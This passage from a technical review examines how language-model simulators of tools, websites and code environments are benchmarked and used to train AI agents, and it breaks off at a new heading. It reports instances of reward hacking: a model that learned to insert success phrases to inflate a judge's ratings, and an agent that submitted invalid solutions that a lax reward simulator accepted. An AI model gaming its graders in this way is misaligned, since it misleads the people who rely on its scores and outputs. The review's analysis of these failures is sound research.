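AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen Team introduced in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, uses a language model to judge predictions instead of requiring exact matches. It contains 2,170 recorded steps by strong agents in the seven domains that the Qwen simulator covers. For each step, the model under test receives the real history up to that point and predicts the next observation. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real output and rates it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency with earlier turns, realism, and quality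 (completeness and concision). The final score is the average rating, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

The judge applies different standards to different content. If the agent wrote a file earlier in the session, a command that displays the file has to return exactly what the agent wrote. The version number of a preinstalled compiler only has to be plausible, because the simulator may have no way to determine it. Timestamps and process numbers need only the right format and a sensible range, so the timestamp that made Qwen3.5 fail on `verify_otp` would pass here.

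The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best overall score, 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. Scores were lowest on web search, where the best was 37.82, compared with 68.49 on software engineering and 70.10 on tool calls. A simulated search engine has to supply facts about a web that keeps changing, and factuality was the lowest of the five ratings under every judge the team tried.

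The Qwen Team first calibrated the judge on a separate task. The judge received the history, the agent's latest action, and two observations in random order, one real and one from a simulator, and had to pick the real one. The team revised the judge's instructions until its accuracy on this task was stable, reasoning that a judge that can do this must be able to detect fine differences between a faithful reply and a merely plausible one. They then had three candidate judges rate every model's predictions and chose GPT-5.2, which was the best at picking out real observations.

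The three judges ranked the models very similarly, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, but Gemini 3 Flash consistently gave higher scores than GPT-5.2. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the absolute scores. A weakness of the calibration is that a judge could recognise a fake from its style without being able to tell which errors would mislead an agent.

The Qwen model's narrow lead is also open to doubt because the team trained it with a language-model judge that used the same five ratings. During training, the model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making it more accurate. In response, the team based part of the reward on programmed checks and gave no credit for such phrases where the output had to match exactly.

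In a separate evaluation with programmed checks, GPT-5.4 scored 72.93, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.72, and the Qwen model scored 67.12. The Qwen model beat the version without simulator training by 4 points with the judge and by 7 with the programmed checks. The training probably improved its accuracy, but the evidence that it is the most accurate simulator is weak.

### Accuracy over whole rollouts

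*EnvSimBench* and AgentWorldBench both give the simulator correct information before every prediction, so its mistakes never build up. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also ran simulators through whole tasks. They fine-tuned two small open models on recordings of GPT-4o acting in text environments, including a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and a shopping site (WebShop).

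Fine-tuning greatly improved single-step predictions. The fine-tuned simulator, built on Qwen2.5-7B, exactly matched the real next observation and reward 99.9 per cent of the time in the household and 98.6 per cent in the laboratory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only three examples in its prompt, did so 77.0 and 73.1 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned simulator was less accurate in the adventure games (70.6 per cent) and the shop (79.1 per cent).

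For the longer test, an agent attempted each task inside the simulator, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means actions chosen in the simulator succeed as often as actions chosen in the real environment. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in the household, 0.91 in the laboratory, 0.92 in the adventure games and 0.67 in the shop.

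The shop was the hardest environment to simulate because the simulator had to invent search results. With GPT-4o as the agent, the ratio was 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when the rollout began with real search results. A little real information at the right point can therefore prevent much of the drift.

A simulator can have a high ratio and still misjudge success. In the adventure games, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on every task according to the simulator, but only 69.4 per cent of its attempts succeeded in the replay. In the laboratory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45.6 per cent of tasks in the simulator and 57.9 per cent in the replay. Simulators built by the same method thus overstated one agent's success and understated another's. These differences matter more than the ratio for reinforcement learning, because the reward depends on whether the simulator judges an attempt successful.

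### Why the scores disagree

In the household and the laboratory, the simulator's prompt listed the full starting state, including what was inside each closed cabinet. A simulator has a harder task when it must work out the state from the history. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on this task. Each of its 1,632 items consists of earlier actions and replies, followed by one more action whose result the model has to predict. GPT-6 Astra got 49.57 per cent right, and the next-best model got 28.13 per cent.

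| Test | What the simulator receives | What counts | Best or average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvSimBench | Stored data and tool code | Exact state after one step | 42.3% (best leading model, without reasoning) |
| AgentWorldBench | Real history | Judge's rating of one reply | 58.71 out of 100 (best model) |
| GlobeBench | Real history | Correct result of one step | 49.57% (best model) |
| From Word to World | Its own earlier replies, plus the full starting state in two environments | Success of whole tasks when replayed | Ratio of 0.67 to 0.96 (average by environment) |

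Measured accuracy on actions that change nothing depends heavily on what is scored. In *EnvSimBench*, models got the state right for at least 99 per cent of these actions, which only required them to list no changes. Their replies were correct in 66 to 84 per cent of the same cases. In *GlobeBench*, where models have to produce the correct output, often from facts that appeared many turns earlier, average accuracy on such actions was 43.5 per cent.

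Accuracy dropped sharply in both tests when an action had wider effects. In *GlobeBench*, average success fell to 5.1 per cent when an action also changed something not named in it, as when deleting a customer's account cancels her orders. About 60 per cent of the items involve such actions, and Saban and colleagues generated nearly all of those to test long histories, so the overall scores do not estimate how often a simulator would be wrong in ordinary use. The benchmark also counts refusals as failures, which lowers the scores of four Claude models.

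The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 56.39 on AgentWorldBench and 14.46 per cent on *GlobeBench*. These results are compatible because a reply can score fairly well on format and realism even if it contains a wrong value.

Exact matching can also make a simulator look worse than it is. The same game state can have several correct descriptions, and many differences in wording do not affect whether the agent's actions work. At 70.6 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of ten exact matches in a row would be about 3 per cent if errors were independent, yet the ratio for whole adventure games was 0.92.

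### What accuracy scores cannot show about a trained agent

A simulator's average accuracy depends on which agent uses it. Li and colleagues trained their simulators on GPT-4o's behaviour, and the Qwen-based one was less reliable with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The ratio for that agent was 0.70 in the laboratory and 0.71 in the adventure games, but 1.00 in the household.

More varied training data can help. In a smaller laboratory experiment, the researchers replaced 4,000 recordings of GPT-4o with 1,000 from each of four agents. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81. Tests such as AgentWorldBench, which are based on strong agents, may therefore miss errors that a weak agent would encounter early in training.

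An average score also doesn't show which errors an agent could exploit. A simulator that gets one in ten timestamps wrong could score the same as a simulator that approves one in ten invalid refunds, but only the second rewards the agent for breaking a rule.

Li and colleagues also tested the simulator's usefulness more directly, by training a small model to imitate 1,000 successful rollouts. In the laboratory, rollouts from the simulator worked as well as real ones. But imitation uses a fixed set of rollouts, so the agent could not search for the simulator's mistakes the way it could in reinforcement learning. The Qwen Team did use reinforcement learning, and the simulator with the higher AgentWorldBench score produced the better agent. However, two simulators are too few to establish how closely accuracy and usefulness are related.

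## Training experiments with simulated tools and websites

Training an agent in a simulator and then testing it in the real environment evaluates the simulator more directly than measuring the simulator's accuracy does. Interpreting the agent's score requires a comparison, ideally with the same agent trained in the real environment instead, and the comparison is fair only if the two training runs are otherwise alike.

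Differences in tasks, computation, real data and outside help can each distort a comparison between training in simulated and real environments. A simulator often comes with a generator of new tasks, and an agent may improve because it practised on better tasks, regardless of how good the simulator's replies are. Real websites can be slow, so an agent that trains on them may get fewer attempts in the same time. A simulator trained on recordings of the real environment uses real data, even if the agent never interacts with that environment.

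The simulator may also be a much stronger model than the agent, and its replies can then contain hints that no real tool would give. Some developers fine-tune the agent on a strong model's rollouts before reinforcement learning. In both cases the agent learns partly from a stronger model, and it could have learned much of the same things without a simulated environment.

### How DreamGym works

DreamGym, which Chen and colleagues released in November 2025, has been tested on three environments with three agents and two algorithms. Its simulator is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that is also one of the three agents.

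Suppose an agent is shopping for a waterproof jacket and clicks on a search result. The simulator receives the task, the earlier pages and actions, and a few similar steps from a collection of past rollouts. To find those steps, the program turns the current page and action into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the past steps whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that one. The simulator then reasons in writing about what the click should do before producing the next page and the reward.

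The simulator learned to do this from recordings of the real environments. For each recorded step, a stronger language model wrote an explanation $R^*$ of why action $a$ on page $s$ led to the next page $s'$. Fine-tuning minimised

$$-\log P(R^*\mid s,a,H,D)-\log P(s'\mid s,a,R^*,H,D),$$

where $H$ is the history and $D$ is the set of retrieved steps. The first term trains the simulator to explain the transition, and the second trains it to predict the page that fits the explanation.

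The store starts with real recordings, and the program adds new simulated rollouts as the agent trains. This keeps the retrieved examples close to what the agent currently does, but a simulated page with mistakes can also be retrieved later as an example.

DreamGym also generates new tasks. It looks for existing tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which it measures by the variance of the rewards over $n$ attempts:

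$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

When each attempt at a task earns a reward of 0 or 1, the variance of the rewards is highest, at 0.25, if half the attempts succeed. It is 0.19 if four of sixteen succeed and zero if all or none do, in which case the task provides no training signal for GRPO. The simulator writes harder variations of the high-variance tasks, and a fixed limit on these variations keeps them from crowding out the original tasks.

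Chen and colleagues take mixed results as a sign that a task is feasible but challenging. However, the simulator determines which attempts succeed, so mixed results could also come from inconsistent grading of the same behaviour, and a task that is feasible in the simulator may be impossible on the real site.

### DreamGym's results

The three test environments are benchmarks that run as software. WebShop is a shopping site with 1.18 million products, ALFWorld is the text-based household, and WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on working copies of sites such as a forum and a shop. In the table, "real" means reinforcement learning on 80,000 steps in the benchmark itself, and "both" means training in the simulated environment followed by 5,000 steps in the benchmark. All figures are percentages of tasks completed in the real environment.

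| Environment | Agent | GRPO, real | GRPO, simulated | GRPO, both | PPO, real | PPO, simulated | PPO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.2-3B | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
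| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
| WebArena | Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| WebArena | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, simulated training was roughly on par with real training on WebShop, where it scored 1.7 points lower on average. On ALFWorld it scored lower in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.6 points, although Chen and colleagues describe the two as on par there too. With GRPO and Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, simulated training scored 68.3 on WebShop, compared with 66.1 for real training, and 71.0 on ALFWorld, compared with 79.8.

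On WebArena, agents trained in the simulator did better than agents trained in the real environment in every comparison, but the numbers of tasks are small. With GRPO and Llama-3.2-3B, the success rates were 13.3 and 7.3 per cent, or about 22 tasks against 12. Real training was also at a disadvantage. The researchers could run only four servers, and so only four sessions at a time, and they reset the sites only after the agent had gone through the whole task set. Rollouts that failed to run properly and tasks that the benchmark graded wrongly stayed in the training data. The result therefore shows that a simulator can beat a poorly equipped real environment, which may be the best that many developers have, but it doesn't show that simulated training is better in general.

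The paper's text also reports success rates above 30 per cent for DreamGym's agents on WebArena, but the highest rate in its table is 14.5 per cent. The table does support a relative improvement of more than 30 per cent.

The same table lists DreamGym's use of real data as zero because it counts only the agent's own steps. The simulators learned from 3,600 real rollouts for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. Many of the WebArena rollouts came from the best agents on a public leaderboard. At about ten steps per rollout, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps for each environment, compared with 80,000 for real training. A simulator may need fewer, since an agent trained in one built from only 10,000 recorded steps passed 50 per cent on WebShop.

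If recordings are available, the agent could also imitate them directly. On ALFWorld, imitating 20,000 real steps gave 61.7, 68.0 and 71.8 per cent for the three agents, about the same as GRPO in the simulated environment. On WebShop, imitation reached only 32 to 35 per cent, so simulated training improved results much more there.

The best results came from adding 5,000 real steps after simulated training. This beat 80,000 steps of real training alone in nine of the twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, by an average of 6.0 points on WebShop and 1.4 on ALFWorld. The WebShop agents needed about half as much real data, even counting the simulator's recordings. A useful further control would be to train an agent to imitate the same recordings before its 5,000 real steps, to show how much of the advantage depends on simulation.

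Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the written reasoning, success fell from 63.9 to 55.8 per cent on WebShop and from 13.3 to 7.3 on WebArena. Without the retrieved steps, it fell to 59.2 and 9.7.

Without the task generator, DreamGym's success rate was 57.3 per cent on WebShop and 7.3 per cent on WebArena. This version is more comparable to training in the real environments, because both use the original tasks. The full system's scores of 63.9 and 13.3 per cent match those of Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop and Llama-3.2-3B on WebArena. GRPO training in the real environments gave those agents 65.0 and 7.3 per cent. If the scores without the task generator also belong to those agents, then on the same tasks the simulator was 7.7 points behind real training on WebShop and level with it on WebArena. Much of DreamGym's success would then come from its choice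 of tasks.

### Help from a stronger model

DreamGym's simulator is the same size as its largest agent. Simia-RL, the system behind the airline example, uses o4-mini as the simulator and trains far weaker agents. Li, Inan and colleagues compared training in a simulated environment with training in the real one on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks in programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email.

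The researchers began with 76 tasks that need only one program, along with o4-mini's solutions. GPT-5 and o4-mini used these to write 30,000 new rollouts, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. They then ran 64 steps of GRPO on the one-program tasks, in either the real environment or the simulated one. They tested the models on harder tasks that need two or three programs.

| Qwen2.5-7B on OfficeBench | Two programs | Three programs |
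|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| After fine-tuning on simulated rollouts | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After further real training | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After further simulated training | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Simulated training gave higher scores on both tests, but judging by the percentages, each test had only about fifty tasks, so the lead was about two tasks in one and three in the other. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, in which the agent imitated rollouts from much stronger models. On the same tests, o4-mini scores 86.3 and 70.9 per cent.

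The teaching can also continue during reinforcement learning. In one example from the paper, the agent tries to schedule an event and fails. The real environment returns a short, fixed error message, whereas o4-mini returns a message saying that the event overlaps with a lunch break, and the agent then adjusts its plan and earns the reward. This reply is wrong as a simulation of the real tool, but it may teach the agent better, since the agent later did well with the real tool's brief messages. The experiment is therefore evidence that training with o4-mini improves an agent, but not that o4-mini reproduces the environment.

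The gains on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test, were smaller. Reinforcement learning in simulation raised Qwen3-8B from 49.3 to 51.0 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1 to 42.8. Li, Inan and colleagues did not compare this with training in the benchmark's real environment, because that also needs a simulated customer.

A better way to separate the simulator's effect from the teacher's is to use the same teacher in both conditions. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this with UI-Simulator. A GPT-4o-mini teacher explores websites and phone apps, and the agent learns by imitating the finished rollouts, without reinforcement learning.

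GPT-4o-mini also writes the simulated pages, in three steps. It predicts the next page in a short summary, drafts the content in prose, and converts the draft into a structured page with a position for every element. Ordinary code handles predictable actions such as scrolling. The teacher explores without a fixed task, setting itself one small goal after another. It then writes an instruction that matches what it did.

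Wang and colleagues also collected a similar number of rollouts by running this procedure on the real test sites. Llama-3-8B completed 2.34 per cent of all 812 WebArena tasks before training, 4.31 per cent (about 35 tasks) after imitating the real rollouts, and 6.28 per cent (about 51 tasks) after imitating the simulated ones. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, Qwen2.5-7B went from zero to 4.7 per cent with real rollouts and to 8.6 per cent with simulated ones.

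Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. On the real sites, many of the teacher's searches found nothing, some pages required a login, and the few available accounts all had similar settings. GPT-4o-mini could generate results for every search and any number of accounts. In a version of the system that also retrieved some recorded pages from the test sites, the agents scored 6.40 per cent on WebArena and 12.9 per cent on AndroidWorld. Removing the small goals from that version made the rollouts more repetitive, and the scores fell to 1.72 and 5.2 per cent. The WebArena score was then lower than the untrained agent's, so training on repetitive simulated rollouts can make an agent worse.

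GPT-4o-mini chose the actions in both conditions, so a better teacher cannot explain UI-Simulator's advantage. But the simulated pages drew on what GPT-4o-mini had learned about the usual contents of websites. The success rates are also too low to show much about whether simulated rollouts would help a strong agent.

### Simulating only part of a programming environment

In programming tasks, code can handle much of the environment with little computation, so a language model has less to simulate. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's files in a real sandbox, so reading, searching and editing them gives exact results. A language model predicts only what happens when the agent runs a program.

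Running the programs for real requires a container, a packaged system with the right version of every library the project needs, and many projects are hard to package this way. Simulated execution avoids this problem, so the researchers could use 16,600 tasks from 3,763 code repositories.

One fine-tuned simulator predicts the output of commands, and another predicts the final test report and the reward. Both were trained on logs of real runs. They also receive the correct fix for the bug and a strong model's analysis of it, neither of which the agent sees. This information, which a real terminal doesn't have, helps the simulators predict test results, but simulated error messages could also give the agent hints about the solution.

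For the closest comparison with real execution, Sun and colleagues had the same expert agents produce 5,700 rollouts in containers and 5,700 with simulated execution. They fine-tuned a model on each set and tested both models, with real execution, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The model trained on simulated rollouts solved 52.2 per cent of the issues and the one trained on container rollouts solved 51.4 per cent, a difference of four issues.

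The simulated replies were still less useful to an agent than real ones: MiniMax-M2.1, a strong open model, solved 68.4 per cent of the tasks with real execution and 60.2 per cent with the best simulator. Filtering may explain why the training results were nevertheless equal. The standard procedure trains only on rollouts that pass the reward simulator, which removes many of the attempts spoiled by bad replies.

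Reinforcement learning in the simulator then raised the main 32-billion-parameter agent's score from 52.0 to 55.0 per cent, or about fifteen more tasks solved. Sun and colleagues did not run the same training with real execution, which might have raised the score by more or less.

Grading was the weak point. The 32-billion-parameter reward simulator agreed with the real tests on 75 per cent of solutions, and 22 per cent of the solutions it approved were wrong. It was still accurate enough for the agent to improve steadily. When the researchers used a less accurate version that graded solutions without reasoning first, the agent began to submit short, invalid solutions that the simulator accepted.

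### Short simulated rollouts on the web

*DynaWeb* uses a different method, similar to MBPO's, to limit its reliance on the simulator. Each simulated rollout starts from a page in a real recording, often in the middle of a task, and lasts at most five steps. A language model then judges whether the task is complete. Half of the training rollouts are expert recordings.

*DynaWeb* trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from web recordings. Its success rate rose from 15.8 to 31.0 per cent on WebArena and from 28.9 to 38.7 per cent on WebVoyager, which uses live websites. The strongest alternative, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on rollouts collected earlier from real sites, reached 26.7 and 32.6 per cent. *DynaWeb* did not compare its agent with one that learned continuously from live sites.

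Rollouts of four or five steps worked best. Shorter ones usually ended before completing anything, and longer ones accumulated errors. The simulator described small changes to a page correctly 97 per cent of the time, but about 36 per cent of actions led to a completely different page, and it got 12 per cent of those pages entirely wrong. If these failures were independent, at least one would occur in about 20 per cent of five-step rollouts and nearly 60 per cent of twenty-step ones.

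In *DynaWeb*, agents trained only on simulated rollouts tended to do worse than the fine-tuned agent they started from. Replacing about 40 per cent of the rollouts with real recordings gave a large improvement, and replacing more added little. These results therefore support combining simulated and real experience, as Dyna does, more than using simulation alone.

### Trained and prompted simulators

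Several experiments suggest that not every strong model makes a good simulator. This is evidence against the idea that simulated training works mainly because a strong model passes on what it has learned.

*DynaWeb* simulates websites with GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fine-tuned on recorded web pages. With this simulator, the agent reached 31.0 per cent on WebArena and 35.4 per cent on WebVoyager, although the paper's main results give 38.7 per cent on WebVoyager for the same system. With the original GPT-oss-120b and only a prompt, the agent reached 20.9 per cent on WebArena. It reached 28.6 per cent on WebVoyager, about where it had started. The two simulators have the same size and pretraining, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning on web pages.

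The Qwen Team found a similar difference on tasks for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, scheduling, files and web browsing. The team extracted user requests and starting states, such as the installed applications and folder contents, from a small pool of real rollouts. It then varied both to produce 4,000 simulated environments, each with a written list of conditions for success. The simulator's training data did not include OpenClaw.

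The agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained in these environments with one of two simulators. With the specially trained *Qwen-AgentWorld* model, its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, both OpenClaw benchmarks. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model without that training, it scored 66.7 and 47.8, a gain of 1.3 points on the first benchmark and none on the second. Both runs used the same new tasks, so the tasks cannot explain the difference. The experiment shows that the simulator's training matters, but no agent was trained in real OpenClaw environments, so it does not show how simulated training compares with real training.

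Even among trained simulators, size is a poor guide to usefulness. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) compared two simulators trained on the same set of about 239,000 recorded rollouts. One was an ordinary language model with 27 billion parameters, which writes each reply from left to right. The other was a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, which starts with every token of the reply hidden and fills them in over several passes. It can therefore choose an arrival date first, for example, and then fill in fields earlier in the reply to match.

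Three small agents were trained with GRPO in each simulator, on household, laboratory and app-based tasks that neither simulator had seen. The agents did better with the diffusion model in all nine pairings of agent and task type, by 5.3 points on average. One reason may again be that the diffusion model's responses are more varied. With the larger simulator, 47.3 per cent of GRPO groups had identical rewards, so the agent learned nothing from them, compared with 34.6 per cent with the diffusion model. The larger simulator also referred more often to things that did not exist in the environment, in 8.7 per cent of turns against 3.9. Deshpande notes that these differences are only correlated with the agents' results, and the main results include no agent trained in the real environments.

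Given these comparisons, a teacher's general ability is unlikely to explain all of the gains. The comparisons also suggest that simulated training still depends partly on real environments, because the simulators that worked best had learned from large numbers of real recordings.

### Simulators compared with generated code

*Agent World Model* compared training in its coded applications with training in a simulator. Qwen3 agents of three sizes trained on 3,315 tasks in 526 of the applications, which GPT-5 had written. For comparison, the same agents trained on the same tasks with the same tools, but with GPT-5 simulating the replies. Both conditions therefore drew on the same strong model.

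The agents then took three tests that none of the applications were built for: BFCLv3, which tests tool calls; τ²-Bench; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools. Each score in the table is an average over the three agent sizes.

| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 as simulator | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Code, with a model grading from the transcript | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
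| Code, with a program grading from the database | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Code, with a model grading from both | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

Training with the GPT-5 simulator changed the three averages very little. Training in the coded applications raised all three, but only when a program compared the database before and after the rollout and a language model then graded the rollout using the program's findings and the transcript. When the grading model had only the transcript, training in the coded applications did about as well as training with the simulator on two of the tests and slightly better on the third. A consistent database therefore seems to help mainly by making better grading possible.

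Grading from the database alone was also unreliable because the applications contain bugs. Two language models reviewed a sample of 100 applications. One found bugs in 74 per cent of them and judged that these made 14 per cent of tasks impossible; the other's figures were 83 and 11.5 per cent. A strict program marks the agent as failing such a task, while a model that reads the transcript can attribute the failure to the application. During training, errors in the environment affected about 4 per cent of rollouts.

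The size of the advantage over simulation also depends on the training method. The agents saw only their most recent steps during training, as they would in use. When the smallest agent trained on full histories instead, its BFCLv3 score dropped from 64.5 to 55.4, almost the same as the simulator-trained agent's score. The comparison with simulation isolates the effect of the environment only if the simulator-trained agents had the same shortened histories.

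Environments written in code are clearly cheaper than those simulated by a language model. Generating 100 applications and their tasks with GPT-5 cost about 57 dollars, and agents could then use them without a model having to simulate every step. Training on only ten applications made the smallest agent much worse than no training, while training on 100 brought large gains and training on 526 brought larger ones.

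The same researchers tested agents from EnvScaler, a similar project with 191 coded environments. On τ²-Bench, the two EnvScaler agents scored 29.0 and 39.4 per cent, while *Agent World Model* agents of the same size scored 22.6 and 33.5. On BFCLv3, the larger EnvScaler agent scored 36.8, well below the untrained model's 53.8. The researchers suggest that EnvScaler built its environments from existing tasks that may overlap with τ²-Bench. They were evaluating a competitor, but the results suggest that agents can do well on a benchmark because it resembles their training tasks, whether code or a language model supplies the environment.

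### A tool simulator in a released model

Simulated tools were also used to develop Kimi K2, a widely used open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to its 2025 technical report, the developers collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 more. They gave many agents different sets of these tools, along with tasks and written criteria for success. Language models played the users, and a tool simulator answered the agents' tool calls.

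The simulator updated a record of the environment's state after each call, so earlier actions had lasting effects. It also randomly varied its replies to include partial failures and unusual cases. A language-model judge then checked each rollout against the criteria, and only successful rollouts became examples for supervised fine-tuning. For programming tasks, where accurate results matter most, the developers added real sandboxes to run the code.

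Kimi K2 learned by imitating selected rollouts from the tool simulator, rather than by trial and error in simulation as in DreamGym. The Kimi K2 report does not compare the model with a version trained without these rollouts, so it is unclear how much the simulator contributed to its strong results with tools.

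## Training experiments with deliberately altered or fictional simulations

DreamGym and similar systems are mostly designed to resemble the real environment. Other developers deliberately make the simulator return errors that are rare in reality, withhold information, or describe a fictional world. They hope the agent will do better in real use than if it had practised on an exact copy. The idea comes from robotics, where researchers call it domain randomisation.

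### Domain randomisation

Robots that learn in simulation often fail on real hardware, because no physics engine reproduces friction, motors and lighting exactly. Domain randomisation trains the policy on many versions of the simulator instead of one. If $\xi$ stands for the settings of one version and $p$ is the distribution from which the developer draws them, training looks for the policy with the highest average return,

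$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right].$$

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the idea to train a neural network to locate objects on a table. They trained it on crude computer graphics with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions, reasoning that with enough variety, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation". The network's average error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images and about 1.5 cm on real webcam images, which was still accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp.

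The airline example shows how this can work for a language-model agent. The lenient simulator raised the success rate of cancelling immediately from 40 to 90 per cent, above the 80 per cent for checking the fare rules first. If the developer makes the simulator enforce the rules properly in a fraction $q$ of rollouts, cancelling immediately succeeds $90-50q$ per cent of the time on average, so checking scores better once $q$ is above 0.2. Training then favours checking, even though the simulator can still be too lenient in most rollouts.

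A simulator still needs to be accurate when its physics is randomised. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe a four-legged robot for which randomisation alone was not enough. Its developers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. Variety can also make a policy too cautious. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), more randomisation made the driver more robust but limited its performance. He and Xu similarly argue that training for the worst case is worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure would be serious, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly.

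An agent can avoid some of this drawback if it can tell which version of the environment it is in. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that roboticists often use policies with a memory, which have adapted well to real hardware. A language-model agent's history already gives it a memory.

### Tools that fail or withhold results

The Qwen Team deliberately altered simulations of tool use in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. It turned recordings of strong agents completing tasks with real tools into prompts for the simulator. Each prompt listed the tools and summarised the hidden state, such as database contents, permissions and which services were available. It also contained control instructions that specified which calls should fail, which intermediate results to withhold, and what final state the task required. For comparison, the team trained the same 35-billion-parameter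 agent in a simulation without the control instructions.

The team then tested the agents on real tools. Tool Decathlon has multi-step tasks in 32 applications, and MCPMark has 127 tasks across several services. The scores are percentages of tasks completed.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary simulation | Controlled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark, all tasks | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
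| MCPMark, files | 16.7 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| MCPMark, Postgres databases | 28.6 | 42.9 | 47.6 |
| MCPMark, Notion | 25.0 | 32.1 | 42.9 |
| MCPMark, GitHub | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| MCPMark, WebArena sites | 33.3 | 28.6 | 38.1 |
| MCPMark, Playwright browser | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Ordinary simulation made little difference overall, while controlled simulation raised the MCPMark score by 12.3 points, or about sixteen tasks. The Qwen Team concludes that simulated training works for these tools only with control. But besides adding faults, the control instructions specified what success required, which could have made the simulator's replies more consistent even if every tool had worked normally. The team itself attributes the failure of ordinary simulation to a lack of "sufficient grounding". To separate the effect of the faults from that of the added information, the team would have had to train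 another agent with the same information and no injected faults.

A simulator with information about what success requires could also leak hints to the agent. The Qwen Team answers that it tested the agents in real environments, on tasks absent from training. These tests rule out gains that exist only inside the simulator, but the agents could still have learned from hints, as agents may have learned from o4-mini's unusually helpful error messages.

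*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the effect of faults alone. Zhou and colleagues kept the code and settings of an existing training program for a 3-billion-parameter agent and replaced only its roughly 4,000 examples, adding typos to the user's request, extra tools with the same name, or misleading tool descriptions. On unaltered test questions, the new agent scored 64.3 per cent and the original 63.8, a difference well within the margin of error. On questions where the first tool call returned an error such as a timeout, the new agent closed about 27 per cent of the gap, although its training data contained no such errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it had learned to retry more persistently. The faults therefore helped by themselves, but the training used fixed examples of single tool calls, so the experiment does not show how much faults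 would help in a long simulated task.

Simulated tool failures can harm training if they are too frequent. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained agents with tools that returned an "unavailable" message at random. Low failure rates had little effect, but a rate of 10 per cent worsened every measure of performance. At that rate, about 88 per cent of rollouts with twenty calls would contain at least one failure. Fewer rollouts then succeed, so the agent receives less useful reward.

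An alteration can also make the grading wrong. If the simulator takes a booking service offline, a grader that expects a completed booking will penalise an agent that correctly reports the problem. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes requests, tools and outputs but keeps the correct tool call and answer the same where possible, so that a program can still check the agent's response. A language model judges the cases where the right response has changed.

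### Search results that get worse

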